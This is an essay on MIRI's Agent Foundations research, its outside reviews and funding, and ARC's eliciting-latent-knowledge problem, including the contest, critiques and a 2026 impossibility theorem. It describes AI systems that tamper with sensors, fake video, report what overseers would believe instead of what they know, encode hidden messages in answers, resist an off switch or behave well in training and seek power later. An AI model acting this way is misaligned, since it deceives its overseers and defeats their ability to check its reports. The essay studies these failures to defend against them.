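Yudkowsky's example is the off switch. People at first joke that they would like an AI to have one but would not want to be the person holding it. Next they recognize the open problem that MIRI calls utility indifference, which is how to design an AI that has no reason to care whether anyone presses the switch. After that comes a solution on paper for an AI with unlimited computing power, and much later a version that works with the machine learning methods in use by then. Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found that an early solution proposed by the researcher Stuart Armstrong was wrong. Yudkowsky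 still counts the failed attempt as a lot of progress, because anyone who has seen it knows that the obvious design is dangerous.

On this view, most of the benefit comes from stating a problem so clearly that others can see it is open, and then from the simple core of its solution. Yudkowsky compares this to causal models, which are diagrams of what causes what. Their basic idea is simple, although Judea Pearl, the computer scientist best known for them, proved many difficult things about them. Yudkowsky expects that the difficult parts won't carry over to real AI systems. If one of MIRI's own solutions looks hard, he takes this as a sign that MIRI is still confused about the subject and is resorting to complicated results for a slight gain in understanding.

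That is an unusual thing for a research institute to tell a potential funder, and more candid than self-serving. It also makes Open Philanthropy's question about difficulty almost useless as a test of MIRI. If reviewers answered "very hard", as with the HOL paper, Yudkowsky could reply that MIRI was still floundering there. If they answered "a day or two", as one did about *Asymptotic Convergence*, he could reply that valuable ideas look that easy afterwards. Neither answer could show that the research was worthless or that it was worth much.

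Some of his claims are easier to test. If a simple core looks obvious only in hindsight, able people who know the problem but have not seen the answer should mostly fail to find it. Open Philanthropy could have given a few computer scientists a problem from one of the papers, without the solution, and a month to work on it. Instead, it asked for estimates from people who had just read the solution, and Yudkowsky expects people in that position to go wrong. For *Asymptotic Convergence*, though, hindsight cannot be the main explanation, because Soares also thought its algorithm was pretty easy to come up with.

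Reviewers can also judge whether a paper makes its problem clear, and two of the papers look weak on this by Yudkowsky's own standard. One reviewer thought *Inductive Coherence* neglected its original motivation, and the adviser who read it noted that it did not even suggest it was about safety. A reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* found the motivation for its setting poorly explained. These complaints are about exposition, and a good idea can survive bad exposition. But if the main benefit is getting more people to see that a problem is open, a paper has not yet delivered that benefit when its expert readers cannot see why the problem matters.

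Soares made a related argument in reply to the remark about computer science sensibilities. He said MIRI deliberately looks for questions that fit badly into established subfields, hoping that some deep problems are not especially hard and only look unpromising to people with standard methods. He called this picking "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". It would explain the reaction he expected from reviewers, that they would find the mathematics rather easy and the subject rather odd. But reviewers would react the same way to easy, odd questions that were unimportant, so the reviews alone cannot settle whether MIRI had found deep problems or unimportant ones.

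### What Soares conceded

Soares agreed with much of the criticism once it arrived. When a reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* wrote that they were not extremely impressed, he agreed and added that neither that paper nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was particularly compelling on its own. He also accepted that *Inductive Coherence* lacked natural examples. He agreed with "pretty much all" of the harsher review of *Asymptotic Convergence*, including its judgment that the algorithm added little to existing knowledge. He defended the paper against the other reviewer, saying that its algorithm works even in cases like the coin example, where standard methods fail, but he added that this still was not a very large result.

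Soares maintained that the relationship between the two papers mattered. One shows how to respect logical connections between claims, and the other shows how to learn from observed patterns. He was surprised that the simplest methods for doing each seemed incompatible, and MIRI's attempt to combine them led to logical induction. Each published external review covered only one of the papers. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence*, who had read about the conflict in a MIRI blog post, thought it was perhaps more interesting than the paper but still not a reason for much optimism.

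When MIRI announced the grant, Soares wrote that the reviews were mostly what he had expected and that the criticisms were reasonable. He either agreed with them or thought the disagreement would take a longer conversation to settle. That conversation would have been about questions larger than these papers, chiefly how hard it is to make an advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

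Someone could predict a cool reception without sharing the reviewers' overall judgement, even if they agreed with many of the particular complaints. Soares's email to Beckstead is the clearest example. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 20% chance of a "good" external review and *Asymptotic Convergence* 8%, but counted the two together as one of MIRI's top five results.

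## How the MIRI verdict looked in later years

Logical induction combines what MIRI's two earlier papers on logical uncertainty had achieved separately. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A program sets the share's price, which is the probability it gives the statement. The program is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can earn unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

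Suppose exactly one of three statements is true and a share in each costs 30 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 90 cents and be certain of getting $1 back. If the market kept making this mistake, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the prices of such statements have to approach a total of $1. The same reasoning applies to the digits of π. If the market always charged 50 cents for the claim that some remote digit is a 7, a trader could keep selling at that price and pay out only about one time in ten. As long as no efficient trader can predict the digits better than that, the price has to settle near 10 cents.

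This answer is neater than anything in the papers the reviewers read, but it shares the weakness an adviser saw in *Inductive Coherence*, because the market can still misprice statements for any finite length of time. MIRI did not offer the algorithm as a practical tool. *Logical Induction* compares it with Solomonoff's theory of induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can run.

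Two mathematics blogs discussed the paper soon after it appeared. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the bloggers were already connected to MIRI. Soares confirmed that one had been an intern there but said MIRI had never worked with the other, Scott Aaronson. Two years later, Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that machine learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction" and were not supposed to be. He considered the achievement to be a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier.

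### Dewey's 10 per cent

In mid-2017 Daniel Dewey, who had studied MIRI's agenda at length for the 2016 review, posted his own assessment of "highly reliable agent design" on the Effective Altruism Forum. This work, which makes up most of Agent Foundations, is an attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way.

Dewey had many conversations with MIRI without getting a crisp argument for this work, so he wrote down the best one he could. The argument was that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and that people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. It was also that designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and that even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so they should understand what they are doing before they build it. Dewey saw this as a case for basic science, which has often uncovered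 important truths that nobody could have predicted. He accepted much of the argument and agreed, for instance, that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying in most of the ways MIRI thought they were.

His main doubt was whether a finished theory would apply to real systems, and he put the chance that it would at roughly 25%. He knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to design or fix an AI system. The nearest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this was much weaker support than MIRI needed.

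Dewey also counted the shortage of enthusiasts among AI researchers as evidence against MIRI's programme. He took seriously the explanation that MIRI lacked support because it worked outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He accepted that explanation for MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a significant advance even though few philosophers championed it. But he had talked to a few philosophers who had evaluated the decision theory carefully, and he had no comparable evaluations of the rest of the programme to rely on.

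Finally, he thought it about 75% likely that other research was more promising, above all Paul Christiano's idea of training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. An AI trained like this would only need to grasp human judgment well enough to check with its users when unsure.

Dewey gave a 20% chance that mature work on highly reliable agent design would significantly help researchers build aligned AI by the time anyone could build advanced AI, if little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other research. Both estimates assume that the work reaches maturity, so his chance that MIRI would get there and that the work would then help must have been lower. He also thought there was more than a 1% chance that MIRI's views were closer to the truth than his, because its staff were thoughtful and had been among the first to see the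 problem.

Soares replied without giving his own figure. He worried that choices that look small early in a design could make the finished system very hard to align, though he did not think advanced AI had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He compared such choices to the way the designers of the C programming language decided, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory is useful, because it combined ideas the field already had. He preferred examples such as Shannon, Turing and Bayes.

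Another reader suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise easily, and that many of their problems would also arise in MIRI's approach. The same reader noticed that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Christiano had once worked on MIRI's approach himself, though, so unfamiliarity with it is a poor explanation for his view.

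Dewey concluded that Open Philanthropy should fund some of this work, partly because few other funders would, but that MIRI was already about the right size for it. He was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

### More money for much the same opinion

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. At $1.25 million a year, the grant was two and a half times the size of the 2016 grant and not far below the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had declined to give.

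The most important reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but said that this person was interested in AI safety and that both the field and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered them outstanding. It had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. This was close to the kind of endorsement Dewey had found lacking. Open Philanthropy also worried less about the signal a large grant would send, because it had by then made several others in the area.

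The review changed the technical judgment somewhat. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had found the technical quality of MIRI's research hard to assess, and now an expert it trusted thought highly of the best result. But this was one expert's opinion of one paper, and Open Philanthropy did not say how many other people it had asked. The more people it asked, the more likely it would have been to find someone enthusiastic.

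Open Philanthropy's judgment about funding MIRI changed a great deal, but its technical opinion of the research's relevance hardly moved. It wrote that the balance of its advisers' views "still leaves us skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". It did see a more robust case than before that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety. Dewey could have agreed with that without changing his 10% estimate.

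The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. The change in the verdict was still large enough that the critic conceded, and the money went to MIRI.

Later grants are even weaker evidence of the research's quality. Good Ventures, which funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists one of $2,652,500 over two years, or about $1.33 million a year. The description mentions alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops and internships, but gives no opinion of the results. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in that year alone. The size of the grants is a poor measure of the theorems, because funding rose sharply just as MIRI was losing faith in its largest project.

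### MIRI's own assessments

In MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, Soares wrote that he had set the "very ambitious" benchmark of a "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020", meaning a theory of an ideal agent that is part of the world it reasons about. He thought logical induction looked like a promising step towards it. MIRI's December 2020 strategy update described some new theoretical frameworks but no such theory.

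By then MIRI had put most of its effort elsewhere. In 2017 it began a second line of research. Soares described this in 2018 as a search for new foundations for AI to replace gradient descent, the gradual adjustment method used to train deep learning systems. The aim was still what he called "deconfusion", or being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He warned that anyone not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either.

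Soares gave no probabilities in 2018, but he thought it "very possible" that MIRI could resolve enough confusion before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people in all areas. "None of us expect this research to die soon," he wrote. MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private by default, partly because they might help people build more powerful AI. Soares admitted that this would make it harder for donors to judge the work. The policy also ruled out another outside review like the one in 2016, at least for the research that MIRI now cared about most.

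Two years later he wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. This is the clearest case of MIRI overrating its own research, and MIRI itself provided the evidence. However, the academics had reviewed a different project. MIRI kept a small Agent Foundations team alongside the failed project but did not try to expand the team.

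MIRI (2024) then announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It thought the alignment field was "very unlikely" to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the change and argued in a footnote that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term. That summer MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team. Abram Demski (2024) reported the closure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* after losing his job. In a year-end update, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

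MIRI (2025) said it had turned from technical research to "raising an alarm", with only a small amount of alignment work continuing in-house. Its main project that year was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI wanted governments to halt the race to build AI much smarter than people. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser post, an employee speaking personally called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee thought the later research push had been the right bet, though it produced "(essentially) nothing", and believed that MIRI's staff had been fairly accurate in estimating a project's chance of working, but offered no record of these estimates.

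In 2026 MIRI received its largest donations yet for the new strategy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, long the main funder behind Open Philanthropy. The money came after MIRI had given up most of the research that the 2016 verdict was about, so it does not amount to a reversal of that verdict.

### Ten years into the advisers' twenty

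The 2016 advisers thought MIRI's agenda especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In late 2026, halfway through that period, the most capable AI systems are all products of deep learning, and no rival approach is close. Deep learning has not yet transformed the world on that scale, but the idea that it will by 2036 is much easier to believe than it was in 2016. MIRI's own researchers seem to agree. In an autumn 2023 poll that most of them answered, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away, or about 2032.

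The advisers said what would follow if deep learning became the dominant approach to AI, and the record so far fits. They did not predict that it would become dominant. Soares made a similar point in 2018, writing that if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the potential impact of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. MIRI has not since pointed to an application of logical induction that made a deep learning system safer.

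Dewey's 10% is harder to assess because MIRI stopped well short of a mature theory. Much of his hope that the theory would apply depended on advanced AI looking unlike the machine learning of 2017. That is now less likely, so by his own reasoning the figure should be lower. But he also said he would become more optimistic about MIRI's approach if serious problems appeared in training AI to reason as people do, so the later difficulties of Christiano's programmes are relevant.

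MIRI came to agree with the sceptics that its research would not make advanced AI safe in time, and so far the sceptics have been right about that. But MIRI had different reasons. The academics had mostly complained that the results were easy, slow to compute or poorly motivated, whereas MIRI gave up the work because it thought the problem was very hard and time was short.

MIRI was also at least as pessimistic about the alternatives. The advisers had doubted Agent Foundations partly because they thought other safety research was more promising. In 2020 MIRI's research leaders said that losing hope in their own project had not made them think better of anyone else's, and in 2024 MIRI judged that most of the field was not working on the main difficulties. If MIRI had adopted the advisers' view, it would have moved to research on deep learning systems. Instead, it asked governments to stop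 companies from building more powerful ones.

Clara Collier, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *Asterisk Magazine*, saw a failure to learn from the success of neural networks. Yudkowsky had once been highly sceptical of them, but their success had not changed MIRI's central argument. The MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on the type of AI, and that deep learning made matters worse because its systems are grown rather than designed. This is consistent with Soares's 2018 claim that an AGI built on the principles of the day would be too opaque to align in practice. If that is true, the success of deep learning was bad news for both MIRI's research and the research the advisers preferred.

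## Eliciting latent knowledge: ARC's odds and its critics

By 2021 Paul Christiano, whose ideas Dewey had preferred to MIRI's, was also working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows. He and his colleagues use a story about a guarded diamond to explain why this is hard.

### The diamond in the vault

A building full of sensors and machinery protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates it. The main part of this AI is a *predictor*, which takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show if the AI carries them out. People rate some of the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video the model rates highly.

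The AI might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video could look good even if the diamond was not safe. More cameras would help for a while, but ARC did not want owners to depend on an arms race against their own security system. ARC thought the predictor offered a better chance, because it could not work out what a hacked camera would show unless it in some sense contained knowledge of the hack.

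ARC therefore adds a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the reporter is honest, the owner can reject any plan for which the answer is no, without understanding how the theft would work.

Training might produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The obvious way to train a reporter is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens and label the right answers. The table shows how the two reporters and a human labeller would answer the question about the diamond.

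| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | No | Yes | Yes |

People can reliably label only the safe diamond and the visible theft, so the training examples include only those two cases. Both reporters match the label on every example and get the same score. Training adjusts the reporter only according to its score, so nothing in the data favours the translator. Adding perfect fakes would make matters worse, because people would label them wrongly and the translator would lose points for correct answers. If 1,000 labels included three such mistakes, a perfect simulator would match all 1,000 and a perfect translator would match 997.

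Training might still happen to produce the translator. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already models the scene and translation may be the most natural way to use what it has learned. But they objected that nobody had an argument that this would happen.

### Building and breaking

ARC's method is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The builder can reply that the situation is inconsistent or that the training would work there. If neither reply succeeds, the builder needs a new proposal. The breaker's situation can be improbable, but the reporter's answer in it must be plainly wrong, and the AI must understand the question and know the right answer.

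To keep these situations simple, ARC usually assumes that the predictor and the human both make inferences using Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The human's network might have one variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might have one for the contents of each point in space. A translator would compute the human's variable from the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues expect real AI systems to be much messier, but they think it would be odd for a method that works on messy systems to fail on a tidy one.

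One of the builder's proposals is to penalise complicated reporters. A translator should be simpler than a simulator, because it only has to encode how the predictor represents the diamond, while a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people draw conclusions. A penalty on complexity should therefore select the translator.

The breaker replies by making the predictor's network bigger. If the predictor models the world as atoms, finding the diamond means combining facts about an enormous number of them, and if it describes the atoms as disturbances in fields, the translator needs another layer. The simulator stays the same size because the people it imitates have not changed. Suppose, for illustration, that a simulator takes a million lines of code. The penalty favours the translator if it takes 10,000 lines, but if the predictor is so alien that translation takes two million, the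 penalty favours the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is not particularly realistic and that nobody could extend it forever, since the physical world is only finitely complex. An engineer might well keep the penalty and see how much it helped, but under ARC's rules the builder loses the round, because other mismatches between human and machine concepts could make translation just as complicated.

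Some counterexamples are less damaging than others. The builder can also penalise computing time, since a translator may reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while a simulator has to do the human's reasoning itself. To defeat this strategy, the breaker has to assume that the human's reasoning is easy to reproduce on all the training questions. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of questions on which it would be hard, and left this open as a promising direction.

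ARC's researchers chose such a strict standard mainly because they feared that a method that works for human-level AI would fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also thought the standard was practical, because they could test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. They hoped the game would produce either a method ready for experiments or a case that defeated every method and made them doubt that ELK was possible.

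### What ARC's members said about their chances

The report's three authors differed on the prospects, and only Christiano gave figures. In December 2021 he gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem.

The 50% estimate is for a demanding goal. The method must get an AI to report what it knows, however training has shaped its internal workings. Training with the method must also take only slightly more computation than training without it, because with enough computation people might simply learn everything the AI had learned. But the goal covers only straightforward questions with unambiguous answers. The estimate has no deadline and concerns whether a solution is possible, not whether ARC would find it.

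The report's introduction, read alone, gives a more hopeful impression than Christiano's 25% estimate. In it, he and his colleagues say they are optimistic about making "significant progress" by the end of 2022, either by getting closer to a solution or by learning what makes the problem so difficult, but they give no number. This optimism is compatible with his 25%, because such progress is easier to achieve than a qualitative change.

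Mark Xu gave his own estimate in April 2022, after about nine months of work on the problem, in a comment that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). He thought a solution to the entire problem in the worst case was still plausible, "maybe 1/3rd chance?" He felt that ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not hit anything like a core obstruction. It is unclear from his wording whether he meant the chance that a solution exists or the chance that ARC would find one. The figures therefore don't show that ARC's confidence fell from 50% to 33% in four months, because they came from two people who may have been estimating different things.

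Neither man's figures cover the two questions that would matter most to a funder: how likely ordinary training is to produce an honest reporter in the systems that companies actually build, and how likely a solution to ELK would be to make advanced AI safe. On the second question, the report states only a belief that ELK contains much of the difficulty of one larger plan.

Nearly all of the report's analysis concerns ontology identification, the task of matching the AI's concepts to human ones when the AI reasons in a simple way. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether this task was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK, which shows how rough the report's other estimates are.

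### The contest

In early 2022 ARC offered outsiders prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposing training methods that handled every counterexample it had listed. A proposal could win without solving ELK if ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK contest, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Only 30 proposals, from 25 people, came in during the first half of the contest, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

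Here the proponents judged the outsiders, the reverse of the arrangement in 2016. ARC also defined the problem and decided which of its own counterexamples were fair. It admitted to many fuzzy judgment calls and to slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves. Some of the winners were hardly outsiders, including Abram Demski of MIRI; Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate; and Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote the HOL paper that its reviewer had admired in 2016.

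Sam Marks won a prize for one of the more elegant ideas, which was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing a fake picture of the room, and does it faster on each attempt. By the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody watching can notice. A translator answers much the same way about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened. A simulator reports the theft on the ninth but says on the tenth that the diamond is safe, so it would be penalised.

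The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. ARC pointed out that the obvious measure, the change in the predictor's internal state, could fail if the predictor stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters the list but can reverse its meaning, which would sharply change an honest reporter's answers.

Other entrants mostly converged on a few ideas. Of the 29 entries that ARC lists under its prize-winning strategies, 16 proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers are useful to another AI, on the theory that honest answers carry the most useful information. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses its answers as a code. When people cannot check the truth, the reporter can give whichever answer sends the other AI the information it needs.

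ARC had a counterexample to every family of proposals in its summary, which covered about 90% of the entries. Nobody won the $50,000 prize for an idea that was new to ARC and either sufficiently promising or impossible to break without a new idea. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that ARC had not thought of, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

This is some evidence that ARC had not overlooked an easy answer, as Xu also concluded that April. It is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of entries. Entrants had at most about two months from the publication of the report. ARC had also told them that better training data would probably not be enough and that they should look for penalties that depend on the model's internal structure, and many people following the same advice will have similar ideas. The contest also couldn't show whether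 a solution would be worth having, because that was a premise of its rules.

### Objections to solvability

The most detailed criticism came from Nate Soares, who argued in a July 2022 post that various alignment plans miss the hard parts of the problem. Astral Codex Ten reprints his passage on ELK. Soares's main premise is that an AI approaching human-level generality may take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly extend far beyond anything in its training.

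Soares concludes from this that the new abilities might not come from gradient descent, much as humanity's technological knowledge built up in culture rather than in genes, so further training might not be able to correct the problems they bring. The AI's concepts might also change too fast for the reporter to follow. He imagines someone who has learned to read mammals' brains as they evolve and has mostly decoded vision. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools that worked on vision are of little use.

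A reporter that kept up would itself have to be very capable, and its makers would need a way to keep it honest through the same sudden change. Soares concluded that ARC was mostly assuming the hard problem away.

Christiano replied that he often thought about capabilities that come from sources other than gradient descent, such as an AI that searches internally for hypotheses. The point about concepts seemed to him to mean only that ARC might fail to solve ELK, and it did not help him see why Soares thought so. He would have been more persuaded if people had examined a range of plausible approaches, become convinced that each would fail, and then used the sharp left turn to explain what the failures had in common. He conceded that Soares might reasonably find ARC's hopes too vague to engage with, since he felt much the same about Soares's arguments.

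Christiano has the stronger argument about ARC's goal. A worst-case solution would have to cope with much of what Soares describes, so the passage is a reason to lower the odds of finding one rather than to work on something else. Soares's criticism is fairer when applied to the work ARC had actually done. The 2021 report mostly assumes that the predictor only draws inferences in an unfamiliar network. For an AI that has learned its own ways of learning and searching, the report offers what it calls a rough hope, which is partly to apply ELK again to the process inside. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC also later accepted that its plan "effectively requires interpretability progress", meaning that people must get better at understanding the insides of trained networks.

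Earlier that year, Yudkowsky had written more bluntly that Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" had no chance of working in real life before the AI company DeepMind destroyed the world. He was commenting in passing on Christiano's work in general and gave no argument about ELK in particular. His claim also includes a deadline and a requirement to work in practice, which Christiano's 50% estimate does not. Someone could agree with both men by thinking that a worst-case solution probably exists but that nobody will find it in time.

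A reader on the forum LessWrong defended ELK against the charge of complexity, pointing out that much of the report covers simple strategies and why they fail, and that the system itself is not very elaborate. ARC responds to the shortage of time by arguing that people should do the theory early. Even if ARC finds no worst-case solution, it expects to leave a stock of training methods that others can adapt quickly when existing ones stop working.

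### Objections to usefulness

Other critics doubt that a solution would be worth the effort even if one exists. Some think the worst-case standard is too strict. Astral Codex Ten, though sympathetic to ARC's reasons, warns that many of ARC's counterexamples will seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre". In *Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?*, a pseudonymous reader complains that the report appears to forbid assumptions about how the AI is built but then makes such assumptions in its examples. After enough examples, this reader could no longer tell which constraints applied.

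ARC had acknowledged that its counterexamples might never arise. The complaint about Bayes nets partly misses their purpose, because a breaker may assume anything plausible about the AI, while a builder's method has to work without that assumption. These different rules are still a real drawback, because they make the builder's defeats poor evidence about real systems. A reporter trained on easy questions might answer hard ones honestly too. Christiano and colleagues recognise this possibility as one of the two main reasons people have for optimism. The other is that weaker AI systems, which people can still supervise, might help to solve alignment before anyone needs ELK. Christiano and colleagues would prefer a method that doesn't depend on either hope.

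Another complaint is that ELK is too narrow. ARC's report calls the problem much narrower than alignment and lists what it leaves out, including the complexity of human values and the search for an adequate decision theory, on which MIRI had spent years. ARC's defence is that a narrow solution might be enough. If an AI can reliably say whether people are alive and safe in a predicted future, people could use it to score futures and train another AI to aim for the good ones. Christiano and colleagues admit that each step of this plan could go wrong, and that an AI trained on good scores might still behave well in training and seek power afterwards. They expect ELK techniques to apply to that problem too, because training would again have to favour an honest system over a dishonest one with the same score.

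In the comments on ARC's announcement of the report, Charlie Steiner questioned whether the narrow questions are as clear as they look. Whether something is "the same diamond" depends partly on how people think about diamonds, and an AI searching hard for highly rated plans may find cases where their concept fails. He did not object to eliciting knowledge for judgments that people are competent to make, but he worried about assuming that they are competent in every case of interest until something goes wrong. Ramana Kumar doubted that a question could have a clear answer if no possible observation would let a person discover it.

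Christiano answered that such cases are easy to construct. In a simple imaginary world whose workings are fully known, one can be certain that the diamond is gone even though nobody living there could find out. He admitted that ARC had no precise definition of an unambiguous question, but he did not think it needed one yet, because the existing proposals already failed in cases where nobody would dispute the right answer. This is a good defence of starting with the narrow problem, but it only postpones Steiner's objection, which would become pressing once a proposal worked in all the clear cases.

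*Is ELK enough?* goes further and supposes that ARC succeeds completely. An AI's plan might involve building a second AI that later tampers with the sensors. If the predictor never works out what the second AI will do, it may not represent the tampering, and even an honest reporter could not reveal it. The owner could instead ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors, but a more roundabout plan would require a more general question.

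Christiano discussed a similar case in the comments on the report. He thought that tampering through another AI makes the problem harder but also gives researchers more to work with. If the predictor reasons about the other AI in detail, the same methods should draw out what it has concluded about that AI's beliefs. If it reasons about the other AI only in outline, he hoped training could get it to give the answers it would have given after working through the details. This would not help with a predictor that never reaches those answers, even in outline, because ELK can only elicit what an AI already knows.

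## Tests and an impossibility proof for eliciting latent knowledge

ARC argued informally in 2021 that training might produce an AI that says what people would believe instead of what it knows. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised this concern in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their theorem is much narrower than the title suggests, but it shows that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee an honest AI, even if people grade every training answer correctly.

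### What the theorem covers

Friedl and colleagues represent the AI's surroundings as a causal influence diagram, a network whose arrows show what influences what. The diagram has separate nodes for facts about the world, the AI's decisions and the score the AI gets in training. A fact is latent if the developers cannot observe it, and the score cannot depend directly on latent facts. In their main example, an AI receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind, and people ask it whether the sun was shining. Nobody measured the sunshine, but it affects the readings, so the AI may be able to work it out.

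One diagram describes the real world and another describes what the AI believes about it. An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if, for every other possible value *ŷ*,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the AI observes),

where the probabilities are the AI's own. The answer is truthful if *y* is the real value. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest call that is false. The definition asks only for a best guess, so an AI that thinks rain 40% likely, and sun and fog 30% each, is honest if it flatly answers "rain".

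The proof is easiest to follow with another of their examples, an AI that judges whether computer code is correct. Suppose an engineer grades its verdicts, and all the training programs are simple enough that the engineer is always right. One possible AI reports whether the code works, and another predicts what the engineer will conclude. Both get full marks in training. Later someone submits a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the first AI calls it faulty while the second calls it correct. If the training method could have produced any AI that gets full marks, it could have produced the second one.

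A companion theorem covers an engineer who makes mistakes during training. If the AI can learn to predict the mistakes, then under some technical conditions every AI with the best possible score is dishonest, for the same reason that wrongly labelled fakes favoured ARC's human simulator. Random mistakes do less harm because the AI cannot predict them. If the engineer misjudges a random 4 programs in 100, the correct verdict still has the highest expected score.

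### What it assumes

ARC's version of the problem also assumes that the developers can reward only what they can observe, that their judgment fails somewhere outside the training examples, and that the questions have clear answers.

The theorem assumes that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables. ARC does not assume this, and saw the mismatch between the AI's variables and the developers' as the core difficulty. If anything, the theorem's assumption makes the negative result stronger, because honesty is not guaranteed even when the AI already thinks in human concepts.

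The more important assumption is that the training method is *indifferent* between AIs that do equally well in training, meaning that for all the developers know it could produce any of them. ARC never accepted this as a fixed feature of the problem. Its proposals to penalise complicated or slow reporters were meant to make training more likely to produce the honest one. The paper's abstract omits the assumption, so its claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty is stronger than the theorem. A method that relied only on behaviour but reliably produced the simplest AI with a perfect training score would not be indifferent, and it would produce an honest AI whenever the simplest such AI was honest.

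The theorem therefore confirms ARC's original counterexample but gives ARC little reason to be less hopeful. ARC was already looking for something other than the training score to separate the two kinds of reporter, and Christiano's 50% estimate was about whether that search could succeed. The theorem shows that developers who know only the training score cannot rule out training going wrong, but it does not establish how likely that is.

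Developers could still reward an AI for what happens inside it as well as its answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide this feedback. Developers could also find out which AIs training tends to favour, or improve their own judgment until it no longer fails on the cases that matter. None of these options is easy. ARC does not seem to have replied to the paper, and by June 2026 most of its research was on other topics.

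### Reading the answer inside the model

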